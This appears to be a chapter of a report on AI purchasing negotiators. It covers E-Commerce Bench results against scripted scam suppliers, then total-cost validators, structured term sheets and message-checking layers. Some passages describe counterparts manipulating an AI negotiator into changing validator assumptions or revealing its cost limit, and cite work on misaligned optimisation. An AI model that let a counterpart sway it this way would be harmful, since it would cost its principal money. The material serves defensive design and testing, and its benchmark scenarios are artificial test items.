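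Ordinary code sets the suppliers' prices and decides which offers they accept. A language model only puts these decisions into words, so a buyer cannot talk a supplier below its minimum price. Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' year-long simulation of a vending business, also includes adversarial suppliers, but language models play them. Fan and colleagues argue that this makes the suppliers' behaviour vary between runs and leaves it open to manipulation.

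Each fraudulent supplier in E-Commerce Bench runs one of five scripted scams.

| Scam | Suppliers | What the supplier does |
|---|---|---|
| Membership fee | 31 | Refuses to sell until the buyer pays ¥1,000 for member prices, which never arrive |
| Future discount | 31 | Promises a very low price on the next order and never honours it |
| False urgency | 30 | Invents deadlines, rival buyers and price rises to cut the haggling short |
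| Short delivery | 30 | Charges for the full order and delivers 60% to 70% of it |
| Defective stock | 30 | Delivers faulty goods with a return rate of at least 40%, before any adjustment for resale price and shipping speed |

The opening price does not reveal any of the scams, because fraudulent suppliers quote from the same range as honest ones. Suppliers that run the first three scams have minimum prices about 22% higher on average, but never higher than an honest supplier's usual opening quote. A price cap that allows that quote would therefore also allow the inflated minimum.

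Small price cuts during haggling are a clue to these three scams. Suppliers that ran them lowered their price by 0.8% to 1.7% of the product's reference price with each counter-offer, compared with 3.9% to 9.9% for honest suppliers. But suppliers that deliver too little or send faulty goods lower their prices at a normal pace, and they are scripted to talk like any other supplier.

### Agreeing to a fee in conversation

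The membership fee shows how an agent's own prose can commit its principal to a cost that a check of the structured offer would miss. An agent orders stock by placing a small block of structured text in a chat message. The block specifies the product and whether the agent is making, accepting or rejecting an offer. Code reads the prices from these blocks and ignores any in the surrounding prose.

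A separate classifier judges whether the agent has agreed to become a member by reading its ordinary sentences rather than a structured block. If the agent has agreed, the system adds ¥1,000 to the bill. An agent that says it would be glad to become a member can therefore owe the fee even if every price in its structured offers is within the cap.

The models almost never paid suppliers that demanded a ¥1,000 membership fee before any goods changed hands. They made only three such payments in 90 simulated years, two by Gemini 3.5 Flash and one by Qwen3.5-Plus. One supplier pitched its membership to GPT-5.5 in January and again in September, with the same opening price for an electric shaver both times, and GPT-5.5 ordered nothing. An upfront fee like this is easy to notice, as is a century of refunds.

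Promises of a future discount deterred the models less. The models concluded 309 negotiations with suppliers who made such promises, compared with 14 for the membership scam and 263 for short delivery. Of the 1,163 concluded negotiations with fraudulent suppliers of any kind, 1,141 ended in a deal. The models may not have believed the promise, since an agent may have ignored it and bought because the current price seemed acceptable. However, an agent that returns for a second order can see that the discount has not arrived.

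### Bad goods from suppliers that seemed fine

Most of the money that reached fraudulent suppliers went to those that cheat after the deal is made. Suppliers that shipped defective stock received 53.4% of the money, and those that delivered less than the agreed quantity received the next largest share. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 spent about 65% of this money, so the breakdown mostly reflects their purchases.

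In one run, GPT-5.5 ordered 150 packs of ibuprofen at ¥112 each from a supplier it had contacted six times before that year. Six days later 103 packs arrived, which raised the real price to about ¥163 a pack. The arrival notice gave the number delivered but not the number ordered, and GPT-5.5 never compared the two, so it didn't notice the shortfall. Inspecting the original offer would not have prevented this. GPT-5.5 placed 17 orders with short-delivery suppliers that year.

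The same model failed to spot defective goods even when it checked. GPT-5.5 bought 12 smartphones at ¥720 each and looked up their returns before ordering more. It had sold four and none had been returned, so it noted the phones' "clean return history" and ordered 20 more at ¥740. But returns take three to seven days to arrive, and the four sales were too recent for any to show up. Ten days later, half the units sold from the lot were coming back.

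The larger problem was that the models kept returning to suppliers that had cheated them. Of the 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers, 943 involved an item that the model bought from the same supplier at least twice. Customers' complaints do not name the supplier, but the agent can trace returned stock to its source with a tool in the simulation. For 17 of the 18 models, fraudulent suppliers also made up a larger share of concluded negotiations late in the year than early on.

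Forgetting may be part of the reason. The simulation deletes an agent's oldest messages when its working context fills up. The agent can save up to 20 notes that are kept when messages are deleted, and it could use them to list dishonest suppliers. But only 2.1% of the models' actions involved the notes, and Qwen3.5-Plus never wrote one.

### Why the top earner was bad at avoiding fraud

Fan and colleagues rank the models on fraud avoidance by the share of each model's order spending that goes to fraudulent suppliers. The table shows yearly averages for seven of the 18 models.

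| Model | Share of spending | Amount spent | Year-end assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.12% | ¥400 | ¥259,000 |
| GLM 5.2 (high) | 1.99% | ¥10,600 | ¥301,000 |
| Fable 5 | 3.46% | ¥49,700 | ¥805,000 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 6.13% | ¥57,800 | ¥416,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.59% | ¥535,600 | ¥702,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.48% | ¥689,100 | ¥1,431,000 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 20.11% | ¥13,100 | ¥1,100 |

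GPT-5.6 Sol made by far the most money but ranked 16th of 18 on avoiding fraud. Fraudulent suppliers made up roughly the same share of the suppliers in every model's search for stock as they did on the full list, so GPT-5.6 Sol was not seeking them out. But it bought from 31.7% of the fraudulent suppliers it contacted, compared with 22.0% for the median model and 4.0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

GPT-5.6 Sol could afford this because the amounts in the table are payments, not losses. Goods from an overpriced supplier can still sell at a profit, and a short delivery still contains more than half the order. Suppose an agent pays ¥10,000 for 100 items, receives 65 and resells them for ¥200 each. Before other costs, it makes ¥3,000. It would have made ¥10,000 with an honest supplier, but its balance still goes up, so nothing forces it to investigate. GPT-5.6 Sol also traded on a much larger scale, with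 282 orders a year compared with 74 for Claude Opus 4.7.

Year-end profit is therefore a poor guide to whether an AI negotiator resists bad terms. A principal could be very pleased with GPT-5.6 Sol's results and never learn that the same business might have earned considerably more with better suppliers.

The best performers tended both to haggle persistently and to avoid fraud. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Fable 5 never accepted an honest supplier's opening quote, and they ranked first, third and fourth on avoiding fraud. Haggling may have helped them identify dishonest suppliers by showing which ones would barely lower their prices. But haggling doesn't reveal short deliveries or faulty stock, so these models may instead have been more careful in general.

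The ranking is rough, because the standard deviation across the five runs was larger than the average share for 15 of the 18 models. GLM 5.2 spent 1.99% of its budget on fraudulent suppliers at its high reasoning setting and 19.68% at its maximum setting. With so few runs, that difference could easily be due to chance rather than a harmful effect of extra reasoning.

### Telling the failures apart

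The spending figures don't show why a model bought from a fraudulent supplier, or why it didn't. E-Commerce Bench does not record refusals, so an agent that spots a scam and refuses to buy looks the same as one that forgets to reply. When a purchase goes through, the payment alone does not show whether the agent missed a warning sign, underestimated the cost of ignoring it, or bought despite knowing better.

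In a more informative test, the negotiator would list the terms of an offer, put a money value on each, and then decide whether to accept. In the warranty example, a negotiator that left the shorter warranty off its list would have failed to notice it. One that valued the loss at $100 instead of $800 would have misjudged it, and one that valued it at $800 but still accepted the $300 discount would have failed to refuse a bad deal. The test should include some harms small enough to be worth accepting for the right discount, to identify negotiators that refuse everything. In half the runs, the negotiator should decide without being asked to list or value the terms, because the request could make it read them more carefully.

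## How can a whole offer be turned into one cost?

A total-cost validator converts every term of an offer into money, adds up the amounts and compares the result with a limit. The AI negotiator then doesn't need to judge whether a $300 discount makes up for a lost year of warranty, because ordinary code does that sum before it lets the deal through. The cost per unit is

C = (M + F + D + W + R − S − G) ÷ n

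Here n is the number of units the principal needs, which may be smaller than the number it has to order. Each of the other letters is an amount of money for the whole order:

- M is what the principal pays for the goods, including any it does not need, adjusted for the payment dates.
- F is fees and freight, adjusted in the same way.
- D is the expected cost of delay, which is the expected number of days late times the cost of each day, less any compensation in the contract.
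- W is the expected cost of failures outside the warranty, which is the number of needed units likely to fail then times the cost of each failure.
- R is the expected cost of unwanted renewals, which is each renewal charge times the chance of having to pay it.
- S is what the principal can get for the units it does not need, after the cost of selling them.
- G is the value of any bundled items that the principal wants.

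The formula values every payment as of the day of delivery. It assumes that money costs the principal simple interest at a rate of r a year. A payment of a due t days before delivery counts as a × (1 + rt/365), because the principal goes without the money for those t days. A payment of a due t days after delivery counts as a ÷ (1 + rt/365). At 10% a year, $10,000 counts as $10,200 if due 73 days before delivery and as about $9,804 if due 73 days after.

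Using the average arrival date can understate the cost of delay, D. If goods are equally likely to arrive ten days early or ten days late, they arrive on time on average, but the expected lateness is still five days, because an early arrival does not offset the cost of a late one. At $200 a day, D is $1,000 rather than zero. Bundled items are also easy to overvalue. A training course with a list price of $3,000 adds nothing to G if the principal would never have bought it.

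This is the earlier formula for the buyer's gain with the terms regrouped. If the goods are worth V to the buyer, it gains V − nC, so a limit on C also limits how bad a deal can be. That limit holds only on average, and only if the estimates are right.

### Costing the two offers

The manufacturer from the earlier example needs 1,000 parts. Offer A costs $49.50 per part on generous terms, while Offer B costs $46.00 per part on worse terms, including a minimum order of 1,200.

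Suppose the manufacturer's cost of capital is 10% a year and it can resell surplus parts for $20 each. It needs 1,000 parts and expects 3% of them to fail after Offer B's warranty ends at 90 days but before Offer A's ends at 24 months. Each replacement costs $49.50. The manufacturer has no use for Offer B's support plan, but estimates a 50% chance that it will miss the cancellation window once and have to pay $2,400. It expects both suppliers to deliver on time, and neither charges for freight.

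| | Offer A | Offer B | Offer B without the minimum order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | $49,500 | $55,200 | $46,000 |
| Handling fee | $0 | $3,360 | $2,800 |
| Adjustment for payment date | −$801 | $481 | $401 |
| Resale of spare parts | $0 | −$4,000 | $0 |
| Failures outside the warranty | $0 | $1,485 | $1,485 |
| Unwanted renewal | $0 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Total | $48,699 | $57,726 | $51,886 |
| Cost per needed unit | $48.70 | $57.73 | $51.89 |

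Offer B's headline price is 7% lower than Offer A's, but its total cost is almost 19% higher. Under a limit of $50 a unit, a total-cost validator passes Offer A and rejects Offer B.

Simpler checks do worse. Adding the handling fee to the headline price gives $48.80 for Offer B, which still passes a $50 cap. A $50,000 invoice limit catches Offer B, whose invoice is $58,560, but only because of the minimum order. Without that minimum, the invoice would fall to $48,800 and pass, although the deal would still cost the manufacturer $51.89 a unit. The other $3.09 a unit comes from the early payment, the short warranty and the renewal, none of which adds to the invoice.

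The table includes failures and renewals at their full amount even though they come later. Discounting them for their dates as well would lower Offer B's cost by about 26 cents a unit, which would not change the result here.

### Who should supply the numbers?

The EU already has rules for how public buyers calculate such a cost. Article 68 of Directive 2014/24/EU, *Life-cycle costing*, covers the costs of acquiring, using, maintaining and disposing of a product. It also allows buyers to count environmental damage, such as greenhouse gas emissions, if its monetary value can be determined and verified.

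Suppose a city needs a pump for ten years and pays €0.20 per kilowatt-hour for electricity. One pump sells for €5,000 and uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, while another sells for €6,500 and uses 7,000. Over ten years, the pump with the lower price costs €25,000 to buy and run, and the other costs €20,500.

The article requires the buyer to announce in advance which data suppliers must provide and how it will calculate the cost from them. A pump maker, for example, states how much electricity its pump uses, but the buyer chooses the electricity price and the number of years used in the calculation. The rules are stricter for environmental costs. The method must be based on objectively verifiable criteria that do not discriminate, be accessible to all interested parties, and require only data that a normally diligent supplier can provide with reasonable effort.

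A private principal would do well to copy this split. The counterpart states the terms of its offer, and the principal uses its own records to decide what they are worth. The principal's finance staff know what borrowing costs, its warehouse staff know what surplus parts have sold for, and its engineers know how often similar parts have failed.

Letting the counterpart supply these figures is dangerous because it could make its offer pass without improving any of the terms. Offer B's supplier, for example, might say that the manufacturer will surely use the 200 extra parts next quarter, so they are worth $49.50 each. It might add that its parts do not fail and that nobody forgets to cancel a support plan. With those three assumptions, Offer B costs $49.14 a unit and passes.

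Offer B suits some buyers. A manufacturer for which all three assumptions are true should get a figure of $49.14. If it also has idle cash that earns nothing, Offer B costs it $48.66 and Offer A costs it $49.50, so Offer B is the better deal. The problem arises when a seller chooses the formula's assumptions about the buyer.

The AI negotiator should not set the assumptions either. It reads the counterpart's messages, so if it can change the resale value in the validator, the counterpart can persuade it to do so. When only the supplier has the relevant facts, such as test results for a new part, the principal can ask the supplier to back them with a longer warranty. A supplier that believes the failure rate it states should be able to offer one cheaply.

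### What happens when the numbers are wrong?

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter for Offer B.

| Assumption | Value in the costing | Lower and higher values | Offer B's cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of money | 10% a year | 0% and 20% | $57.25 and $58.21 |
| Resale value of a spare part | $20 | $0 and $40 | $61.73 and $53.73 |
| Failures outside the warranty | 3% | 1% and 6% | $56.74 and $59.21 |
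| Chance of missing the cancellation window | One in two | Zero and certain | $56.53 and $58.93 |

None of these changes brings Offer B under $50. With the other assumptions unchanged, that would require a spare part to be worth $58.63, which is more than a new one costs. The manufacturer can therefore be quite confident in rejecting Offer B, even though its figures are all rough estimates.

The version without the minimum order is much closer to the limit. If the manufacturer is certain to cancel the support plan in time, the cost drops from $51.89 to $50.69, and the offer then passes if no more than 1.6% of the parts fail. A validator can handle such cases by running the formula twice, once with the most favourable plausible assumptions and once with the least favourable. It accepts the offer if the cost is under the limit both times, rejects it if the cost is over both times, and otherwise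 refers it to a person.

Some errors come from the formula's structure. The costing assumes that the manufacturer misses the cancellation window at most once. If it has a one-in-two chance of missing the window every year until it cancels, the expected number of charges is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which adds up to one. The expected cost of renewals is then $2,400 instead of $1,200.

Failure rates may depend on the offer. A supplier that knows its parts wear out early has more reason to shorten the warranty than one whose parts last. The manufacturer's engineers will probably have the average failure rate across all suppliers, which would then be too low for Offer B.

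Errors in the cost estimates also stop cancelling when the principal picks the offer with the lowest estimate. Suppose ten offers all really cost $50 a unit, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $2. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about $46.90 on average, so the principal will think it has saved about $3 a unit when it has saved nothing. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes the same effect in machine learning, where a system that chooses by estimated value tends to pick options whose value it has overestimated. Getting more quotes makes the underestimate larger, but also makes it more likely that one of the offers is actually cheap.

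### Choosing between offers with a formula

A formula used to reject bad offers can also rank the good ones. In a scoring auction, the buyer announces a formula, suppliers bid on price and other terms, and the best-scoring bid wins. *Properties of scoring auctions* (Asker and Cantillon, 2008) reports that by 2003, 38 US states were using a version called A+B bidding for large road projects in which time was critical. The state multiplies the number of days the work will take by the daily cost of the disruption to road users, then adds the result to the contractor's price.

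Suppose a day of roadworks costs drivers $10,000. A contractor that bids $10 million and 200 days scores $12 million, and one that bids $10.4 million and 150 days scores $11.9 million and wins.

Many buyers score offers in points instead of money, which can produce odd results. *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms* (2026) compares a linear rule for scoring prices with a ratio rule, under which a bid's price score depends on the ratio between its price and the lowest price bid. Under the ratio rule, the price score can never exceed the weight on price. If that weight is 30 points out of 100, a supplier more than 30 points behind a rival on quality cannot win at any price.

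A ratio rule also means that a losing bid can change which of the other bids wins. Suppose the bid with the lowest price gets 30 points for price, other bids get proportionately fewer, and each bid can get up to 70 points for quality.

| Bid | Price | Quality points | Total with two bidders | Total with three bidders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $100 | 50 | 74 | 62 |
| Y | $80 | 45 | 75 | 60 |
| Z | $40 | 10 | Does not bid | 40 |

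Y beats X until Z submits a cheap, poor offer that has no chance of winning. Z's low price cuts Y's lead over X on price from six points to three, and X wins. A supplier in X's position could arrange for a friend to submit Z's bid. A total-cost formula prevents this trick because it gives each offer a dollar cost that does not depend on the other bids.

The buyer may not want to announce its true values. Che (1993), in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions*, found that the best formula for the buyer rewards quality less than the buyer values it. Suppose an extra month of warranty is worth $150 to the buyer and costs a supplier $50 to provide. If the formula credits the month at $150, the supplier can add it, raise its price by $150 with no change in its score, and keep $100. If the formula credits $120, the supplier can keep only $70. The drawback is that a supplier whose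 cost is $130 will not offer the month, although the buyer would have gained from it.

*Scoring and Favoritism in Optimal Procurement Design* (2024) reaches the same result in a newer model but finds an exception. The buyer should use its true values when the suppliers' hidden differences in efficiency do not affect what extra quality costs them.

Underrewarding quality works only if suppliers believe that the buyer will stick to the announced formula, even when it would prefer a different bid once all the bids are in. It is a way to rank rival bids, and using it in a validator would be a mistake. A validator that valued a month of warranty at the shaded $120 would undercount the harm of losing one and pass some offers that leave the principal worse off. If there is real competition, it makes sense to rank the bids with the shaded values and then check the winner with the true ones.

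Suppliers can exploit an accidental error in the formula's values. Suppose the manufacturer's validator values spare parts at $40 each when they sell for only $20. A supplier that can make parts for $30 offers 2,000 of them at $45, with payment on delivery and a full warranty. The validator takes the price of $90,000, subtracts $40,000 for the 1,000 spares, and gets exactly $50 for each of the 1,000 parts needed. The real cost is $70. The supplier's profit is $30,000, compared with $20,000 from selling 1,000 parts at $50. This is similar to skewed bidding, except that the buyer has misjudged a value instead of a quantity.

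### One cost limit or a limit on each term?

The main alternative to a single cost limit is a separate limit on each term, such as a headline price of at most $50, a warranty of at least 24 months and no payment before delivery. Separate limits don't require estimates of failure rates or resale values, and a supplier can see at once why its offer failed.

But like fixing the terms in advance, they block good trades. Suppose a supplier offers the 1,000 parts at $44 each on Offer A's terms, except that the warranty lasts 18 months instead of 24. If 1% of the parts fail in those six months, the shorter warranty costs the manufacturer $495, but the total price is $5,500 lower than Offer A's. The total-cost formula gives $43.78 a unit, which makes this clearly the best offer so far, but a rule that requires a 24-month warranty would reject it.

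Asker and Cantillon prove a general version of this point. A buyer always does better with a scoring auction that uses its true values than with an auction that sets minimum standards and then takes the lowest price. Under minimum standards, every supplier offers exactly the minimum, because exceeding it adds cost without helping the supplier win. Under scoring, each supplier offers the combination of terms that creates the most value given its own costs. Suppose a supplier could deliver five days faster for $250, and the faster delivery is worth $1,000 to the buyer. The supplier has a reason to deliver faster only in the scoring auction.

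The proof assumes that several similar suppliers compete for the contract, that their private costs are independent, and that the buyer can write every term that matters into the contract. A principal that bargains with only one supplier benefits less from a cost limit. If that supplier learns the formula and the limit, it can worsen Offer A until the offer costs $49.99. The principal might therefore tell suppliers roughly what it values, so that they can propose useful trades, but keep the limit secret.

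EU lawmakers are weighing a similar choice. More than 60% of public contracts in the EU go to the cheapest offer, according to *Public procurement to focus on long-term value, instead of short-term price tag* (2026), a statement by the environmental campaign group ECOS. A law that the European Commission proposed in September 2026 would normally give quality at least 30% of the weight in an award, or 50% for labour-intensive contracts. But the Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act* explains that buyers could still decide on price alone if the specifications or contract conditions ensure good enough quality. Public buyers could therefore either score the non-price terms or set them as requirements.

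Separate limits can also be too loose when a deal reaches all of them at once. Suppose the manufacturer allows a headline price of $50, a fee of $3, a minimum order of 1,200, payment 30 days in advance, and Offer B's warranty and support plan. Each may look tolerable alone, but an offer at all of these limits costs $62.81 a unit.

One cost limit is therefore better for most terms, but it protects poorly against rare, large losses, because an expected cost can be small when the possible loss is ruinous. Offer B requires a payment of $58,560 before delivery. If there is a 1% chance that the supplier goes bankrupt and delivers nothing, the expected loss is $586, or 59 cents a unit. A company that places thousands of such orders can treat this as a routine expense. A small manufacturer might not survive losing the full payment once, and it has little way of knowing whether the chance of bankruptcy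 is 1% or 5%.

A hard limit helps here because it works whatever the probability is. If the manufacturer never pays more than 20% before delivery, it can lose at most $11,712 of the $58,560. A limit also helps with terms that the formula may value wrongly. In the example of the overvalued spare parts, a maximum order of 1,200 would have kept the real cost of a passing offer to $54 instead of $70.

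Theoretical work on AI systems supports the use of such limits. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a machine that optimises a measure covering only some of the things its user cares about, when improving one thing uses up resources that another needs. If the process settles down, everything the measure omits ends at its lowest possible value, because the machine can raise the measure by taking from any omitted thing that is still above its minimum. Under some further conditions, the user can end up arbitrarily badly off if that lowest value is low enough.

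Similarly, a supplier bargaining against a validator gains nothing from a term that the formula leaves out, and it usually saves money by weakening that term. A minimum standard limits the loss even if nobody has worked out what the term is worth. The safest design therefore combines a cost limit with a few hard limits on the terms that could cause a disaster. The hard limits should be loose enough to allow ordinary trades, like the 18-month warranty.

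### Searching for the worst offer that passes

A validator that works on typical offers may still fail badly on an unusual one, and a counterpart has a strong incentive to look for such an offer. Before the counterpart does, the principal should search all the offers that the validator would pass for the one with the highest true cost.

To run it, the principal sets a range for each term and writes a second cost formula using the best available estimates. Code then generates offers across those ranges, discards any the validator rejects, and reports the most expensive of the rest. If prices and fees vary in steps of ten cents, orders in steps of ten parts and payment dates in steps of one day, the manufacturer's example has about 24 million possible offers, which an ordinary computer can check in minutes.

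The table gives the results for offers with headline prices from $40 to $50, fees of up to $3, orders of 1,000 to 1,200 parts, and payment between 30 days before delivery and 60 days after. Each offer has either Offer A's or Offer B's warranty and may include the support plan. The true cost uses the same assumptions as the costs of Offers A and B.

| Validator | True cost per unit of the worst passing offer |
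|---|---|
| Headline price of at most $50 | $62.81 |
| Headline price plus fee of at most $50 | $59.18 |
| Invoice of at most $50,000 | $53.10 |
| Total cost of at most $50 a unit, spare parts valued at $40 | $54.00 |
| Total cost of at most $50 a unit, all values correct | $50.00 |

The total-cost validator with one wrong value does slightly worse than the plain invoice limit, so a more elaborate check is not necessarily safer. A principal that cannot estimate resale values should probably count spare parts as worthless.

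The true cost of a passing offer can exceed the limit by no more than the largest amount by which the validator underestimates the cost of any passing offer. If the validator overvalues each spare part by $20 and an offer can include at most 200 of them, that amount is $4,000, or $4 a unit. If several values are wrong, the underestimates can add up.

*The Importance of Pessimism* proves a related bound on the loss from choosing the option that an estimate ranks best. The loss is at most the sum of two amounts, neither of which involves the estimate's average accuracy. The first is small if there is at least one good option that the estimate does not underrate by much. The second is the largest amount by which the estimate overrates any option, however strange.

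*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows how few errors can make disaster possible. In its simplest model, an agent's values may differ from people's on a small share of the possible outcomes. If people regard no outcome as perfect, being wrong about one outcome is enough. In the paper's example, an agent controls two railway switches and ranks three of the four settings exactly as people do. But it gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes the trains crash, and it will choose that setting if it optimises hard enough. The proof shows that such an error can exist, not that a given formula contains one. A validator can use the search to find out whether it does.

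The search cannot find a cost that both formulas leave out. If neither includes the risk that a supplier goes bankrupt, paying in advance will look almost free in every result. People who did not write the first formula should therefore write the second, ideally starting from what past orders actually cost.

A validator that rejects every offer would pass this test, so the principal should also search for the rejected offer with the lowest true cost. With a rule that requires a 24-month warranty, this search would find offers like the one at $43.78, and the principal could then decide whether the rule's simplicity is worth nearly $5 a unit.

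## What must a structured term sheet contain?

A total-cost validator can only price terms that are in a form code can read. A structured term sheet provides that form by stating every binding term of the deal in a fixed list of typed fields. Each typed field accepts only one kind of value, such as a date, a whole number or a choice from a list.

Here is a sheet for the manufacturer's order of 1,000 parts, with the ranges it might set if it needs them in March 2027.

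| Field | Type and unit | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Part number from the manufacturer's catalogue | The part it needs |
| Unit | Number of pieces in each unit | 1 |
| Headline price | US dollars per unit | $0 to $50 |
| Minimum and maximum quantity | Two whole numbers of units | 1,000 to 1,200 |
| Delivery date | Calendar date of arrival | March 1 to 31, 2027 |
| Delivery place and freight | Choice of address, choice of who pays | Main warehouse, supplier pays |
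| Fees | List of charges, each with a name, an amount in US dollars and a trigger | At most $3 per unit in all, approved triggers only |
| Payments | List of amounts in US dollars, each with a date and a milestone | At most 20% of the total before delivery |
| Total | US dollars | $0 to $60,000 |
| Contract length | Whole months, zero for a single purchase | 0 to 12 |
| Renewal | Choice of none, by new agreement, or automatic at a stated price | None or by new agreement |
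| Notice period | Whole days before the contract ends | 0 to 30 |
| Warranty length | Whole days from delivery | 365 to 1,095 |
| Warranty remedy | Choice of repair, replacement or refund, with a maximum in US dollars | Any, with a maximum no lower than the part's price |
| Warranties implied by law | Choice of kept or excluded | Kept |
| Bundled items | List of items, each with a quantity, a price, and its own length, renewal and notice period | Approved items only |
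| Cancellation cost | US dollars, with the date from which it applies | At most 10% of the total |

The ranges are loose so that ordinary trades, such as the 18-month warranty, still fit and the cost limit is the main constraint. If both suppliers deliver in March, Offer A fits every range. Offer B fails because its warranty lasts 90 days, it requires full payment before delivery, and its support plan renews automatically.

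The piece count and the arrival date guard against two tricks described earlier, which are shrinking the pack and promising only a dispatch date. A fee's trigger is the event that makes it payable, such as the order itself or a late payment. Without the trigger, the validator can't distinguish a certain charge from an unlikely one. The minimum quantity is the least the buyer must take, and the maximum is the most the supplier may bill for, so the two are equal in a simple order.

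### Missing, empty and unknown fields

Every field needs an explicit value, even if it is zero or "none". If the warranty field is blank, the supplier may be offering no warranty or relying on whatever the law provides, or the two sides may never have discussed it. A validator cannot determine which of these is true, so it should reject the sheet.

Some negotiation software instead fills in missing terms. In the experiment reported in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), an agent making a counteroffer includes only the terms it wants to change, and the software copies the rest from the offer on the table. This saves repetition in an experiment but is risky in a purchase. A buyer that answered Offer B with only a price of $44 would take on the 90-day warranty and the advance payment without stating them, and a validator that checked only the buyer's message would detect no problem.

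A term sheet must also include a fee list, and the validator rejects any sheet without one. If the list is empty, the supplier may not charge any fees. This gives the supplier a reason to list every fee it intends to collect. If an empty list meant only that the supplier had not mentioned fees yet, the supplier would do best to leave it empty and add the handling charge to the invoice. The same rule suits bundled items.

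The validator should also reject any field it does not recognise. Much software ignores unfamiliar fields. If a supplier adds a field called "restocking charge" with a value of $400, a validator that ignores it will leave the $400 out of the calculated cost, but the charge will still be in the document that the parties sign. Repeated fields are also dangerous, because if a term sheet gives two warranty lengths, one program may read the first and another the last. A free-text field for "notes" would defeat these checks, because a supplier could put any term there.

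A strict validator will reject harmless offers just because they contain an extra field. A person can add the field to the term sheet if it proves useful.

### The validator, step by step

```
check(sheet):
  # Completeness (an empty list counts as a value)
  if a required field is missing or blank: REJECT
  if a field is unknown, repeated or of the wrong type: REJECT

  # Ranges
  if any value is outside its permitted range: REJECT

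  # Rules across fields
  if minimum quantity > maximum quantity: REJECT
  goods = maximum quantity × headline price + bundled items
  fees  = all fees triggered by the order itself
  if goods + fees ≠ total: REJECT
  if sum of payments ≠ total: REJECT
  if any payment is dated before its milestone: REJECT

  # Total cost per needed unit
  low  = cost on the most favourable plausible assumptions
  high = cost on the least favourable plausible assumptions
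  if high ≤ cost limit: PASS
  if low > cost limit: REJECT
  otherwise: ESCALATE to a person
```

The last block uses the total-cost formula, which also includes fees that may never fall due, such as a late-payment charge, weighted by how likely they are.

Rules that compare fields catch errors that checking each field separately would miss. Offer B's supplier might enter a total of $55,200, which is 1,200 parts at $46, but schedule a payment of $58,560. Both figures are within range, but they differ by the $3,360 handling fee, which the supplier left off the fee list. The validator rejects the sheet because the payments don't add up to the total. If the supplier leaves the fee out of the payments too, the sums agree, but the supplier can't charge the fee because the fee list is empty.

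The milestone rule is easier to get around. It stops a contractor from collecting a payment for approved plans before the buyer has approved them, but a supplier can satisfy it by naming "signing" as the milestone for the whole price. The sheet therefore also limits payments before delivery to 20%.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) describes a working validator for contracts with three prices, five production weeks and six payment weeks. A language model first turns the contract's text into fields. Contracts with a missing value or a value of the wrong type are excluded from further analysis. For the rest, ordinary code checks the totals, the payment arithmetic, the customer's budget, the minimum quantities, and whether the producer has the stock and resources to deliver.

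In one set of negotiations between language models, all 1,403 proposals had complete fields, but code flagged 45 as structurally inconsistent and 160 as over budget, with five in both groups. A check for completeness alone would have passed the 200 flagged proposals, about one in seven of the total.

The same validator records arithmetic errors without correcting them, and a purchasing validator should do the same. If code quietly changed Offer B's total from $55,200 to $58,560, it would be adding the handling fee on the supplier's behalf. The validator should return the sheet with the name of the failed check, so that the AI negotiator can ask for a corrected sheet. It should leave out the cost limit, because a counterpart might get the negotiator to reveal it.

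### A checking layer for messages between agents

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) describes a layer, built for the A2A standard, that checks messages while two agents are still bargaining. Google announced A2A in 2025 for passing tasks and messages between agents. The standard specifies how messages travel but doesn't check whether the offers in them make sense.

The layer uses a list of required fields and rules for each type of negotiation. In alternating offers, for example, every offer must include a turn number, a proposed division of each item and a deadline. The turn number must rise by one each time, and nobody may change the deadline. A program between the agents checks each message before delivering it. If a message breaks a firm rule, the program returns it to its author with an error. If a message is allowed but looks like a mistake, such as an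 offer that is worse for its author than their previous one, the program flags it and still delivers it. The program also keeps a log. Adding a new type of negotiation requires only a new file of rules.

The rules themselves need testing. Under one rule, the shares of an item that the two agents claim in their latest proposals cannot total more than 100%. As written, this would block ordinary haggling, because two agents that each ask for 60% would break the rule.

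Albayaydh and Zhao tested the layer on a much simpler problem than a purchase. Two agents divided 100 units of one good and 100 of another. One agent valued the first good at 2 points a unit and the second at 1, and the other agent valued them the other way round. The best division was therefore worth 400 points in total, and an even split of both goods was worth 300. Efficiency is the total value of an agreement as a share of 400. Each of two older Meta models bargained against a copy of itself in 30 trials under each condition.

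| Model | Condition | Agreements | Average efficiency of agreements | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90.0% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Required fields, no checks | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Required fields, checked | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Required fields, no checks | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
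| Llama 4 Scout | Required fields, checked | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

Albayaydh and Zhao regard the smaller spread under checking as their most robust finding. It is convincing for Llama 3.1, but with 30 trials per condition, the drop from 6.6 to 5.8 points for Llama 4 Scout could easily be due to chance. Checking did little to raise average efficiency, which fell slightly for Llama 4 Scout.

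The difference in agreement rates is also smaller than it looks. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three failed conversations from Llama 3.1 and found that two had ended in real agreements. The program missed them because the agents had not put the word "accept" where the program checked for it. Llama 3.1's true agreement rate was therefore about 97%. The mistake also supports using fields, because code can read them without searching a conversation.

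In a separate auction test, the winner paid the second-highest bid, so a bidder's best strategy was to bid what the item was worth to it. The bidder who valued the item most won all 30 auctions with both models. The winning Llama 4 Scout bidder bid its true value every time, while the winning Llama 3.1 bidder did so only once. In a third test, three agents tried to divide five tasks among themselves and reached agreement in one of 24 attempts.

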